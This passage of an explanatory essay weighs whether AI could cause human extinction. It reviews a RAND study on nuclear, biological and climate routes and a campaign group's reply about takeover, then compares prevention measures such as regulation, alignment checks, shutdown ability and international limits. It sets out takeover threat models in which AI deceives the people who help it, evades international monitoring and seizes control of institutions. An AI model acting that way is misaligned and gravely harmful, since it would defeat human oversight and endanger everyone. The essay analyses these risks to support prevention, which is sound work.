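Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that it would be very hard for AI to cause human extinction. Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, led a team of three that examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. They did not examine whether AI would try.

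Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because people are numerous and widely spread. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone, but to cause extinction, AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

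Vermeer concludes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get help from people while keeping them deceived, and be able to keep operating without humans. If that is right, human extinction would require an intent to exterminate, which hardly anyone had towards the animals that went extinct. People might lose their power or most of their population to an indifferent AI, but some would survive, as gorillas have.

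The coyote's survival offers some support, since people are even more widespread than coyotes. Most of the species that people wiped out by accident lived on one island or in one river.

Land clearing by machines could drive humans extinct by accident only if the machines took almost every field on Earth, including those on remote islands. If one ten-thousandth of today's farmland remained and fed people as well as the average farm does now, it could still support about 800,000 people. Taking every field has not been worthwhile in any economy so far.

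Changing the air, by contrast, affects every refuge at once. Vermeer assumes that AI would have to evade international monitoring to produce enough of the dangerous gases. But if people had already lost control of governments and factories, there might be no monitoring to evade. A machine economy that did not need a habitable climate could release the gases as a by-product. Vermeer's claim about accidents therefore seems sound while people are in charge, but much less secure if they lose control.

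In *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, makes the related objection that those who seize power rarely kill everyone first. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. The group argues that an AI system that had gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed. It also says a superintelligent system might use methods other than the three RAND studied.

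The reply is persuasive about an AI system's ability but says little about its motive. A system with secure control over people would not need to kill them for its own safety, so it would need another reason, such as wanting the land they used. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that any extinction argument must explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. The Observatory explains why intervention might fail after a takeover, but in its account, whether adaptation and recovery would also fail depends on the AI system's goals.

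### What each reading implies for prevention

The structural reading supports rules that bind all competitors at once, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends safety regulation, international agreements and human control over important decisions. To protect people's influence more broadly, Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking AI systems' share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, limiting the influence those systems can accumulate, strengthening human control over institutions, and studying how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

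Under the takeover framing, the first priority is to give AI systems goals compatible with human survival. Developers would need reliable ways to do this and to check before release that a system has those goals. Until they have such methods, they could limit what a system can access and keep the ability to shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the methods to arrive in time, so they want governments to agree to stop the development of superintelligence.

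Preventing harm from many indifferent agents would require both kinds of measure. One safe system would not be enough if others could outcompete it, and an agreement among companies would not restrain systems with goals of their own. Hendrycks recommends combining several imperfect protections, including better training objectives, internal checks that act like a conscience, human regulators, and coalitions of AI systems that restrain the selfish ones.

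Some measures that reduce one of these dangers increase the other. Merging all advanced AI work into a single project would end the race between developers, but there would be no rival to contain a mistake in its system. Spreading capable AI systems widely would make it harder for any one of them to take over, but easier for competition to displace people. An enforced international limit on the most dangerous systems would avoid this trade-off, because it would reduce both the pressure to race and the chance that anyone builds a system capable of seizing power.

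Enforcement would be easiest while there are few developers. A few companies build the most capable AI systems in very large data centres, so these companies are more like the Antarctic factory ships than the hundreds of small boats in the Gulf of California. But effective inspection of the factory ships began only after whalers had killed nearly all the Antarctic blue whales.
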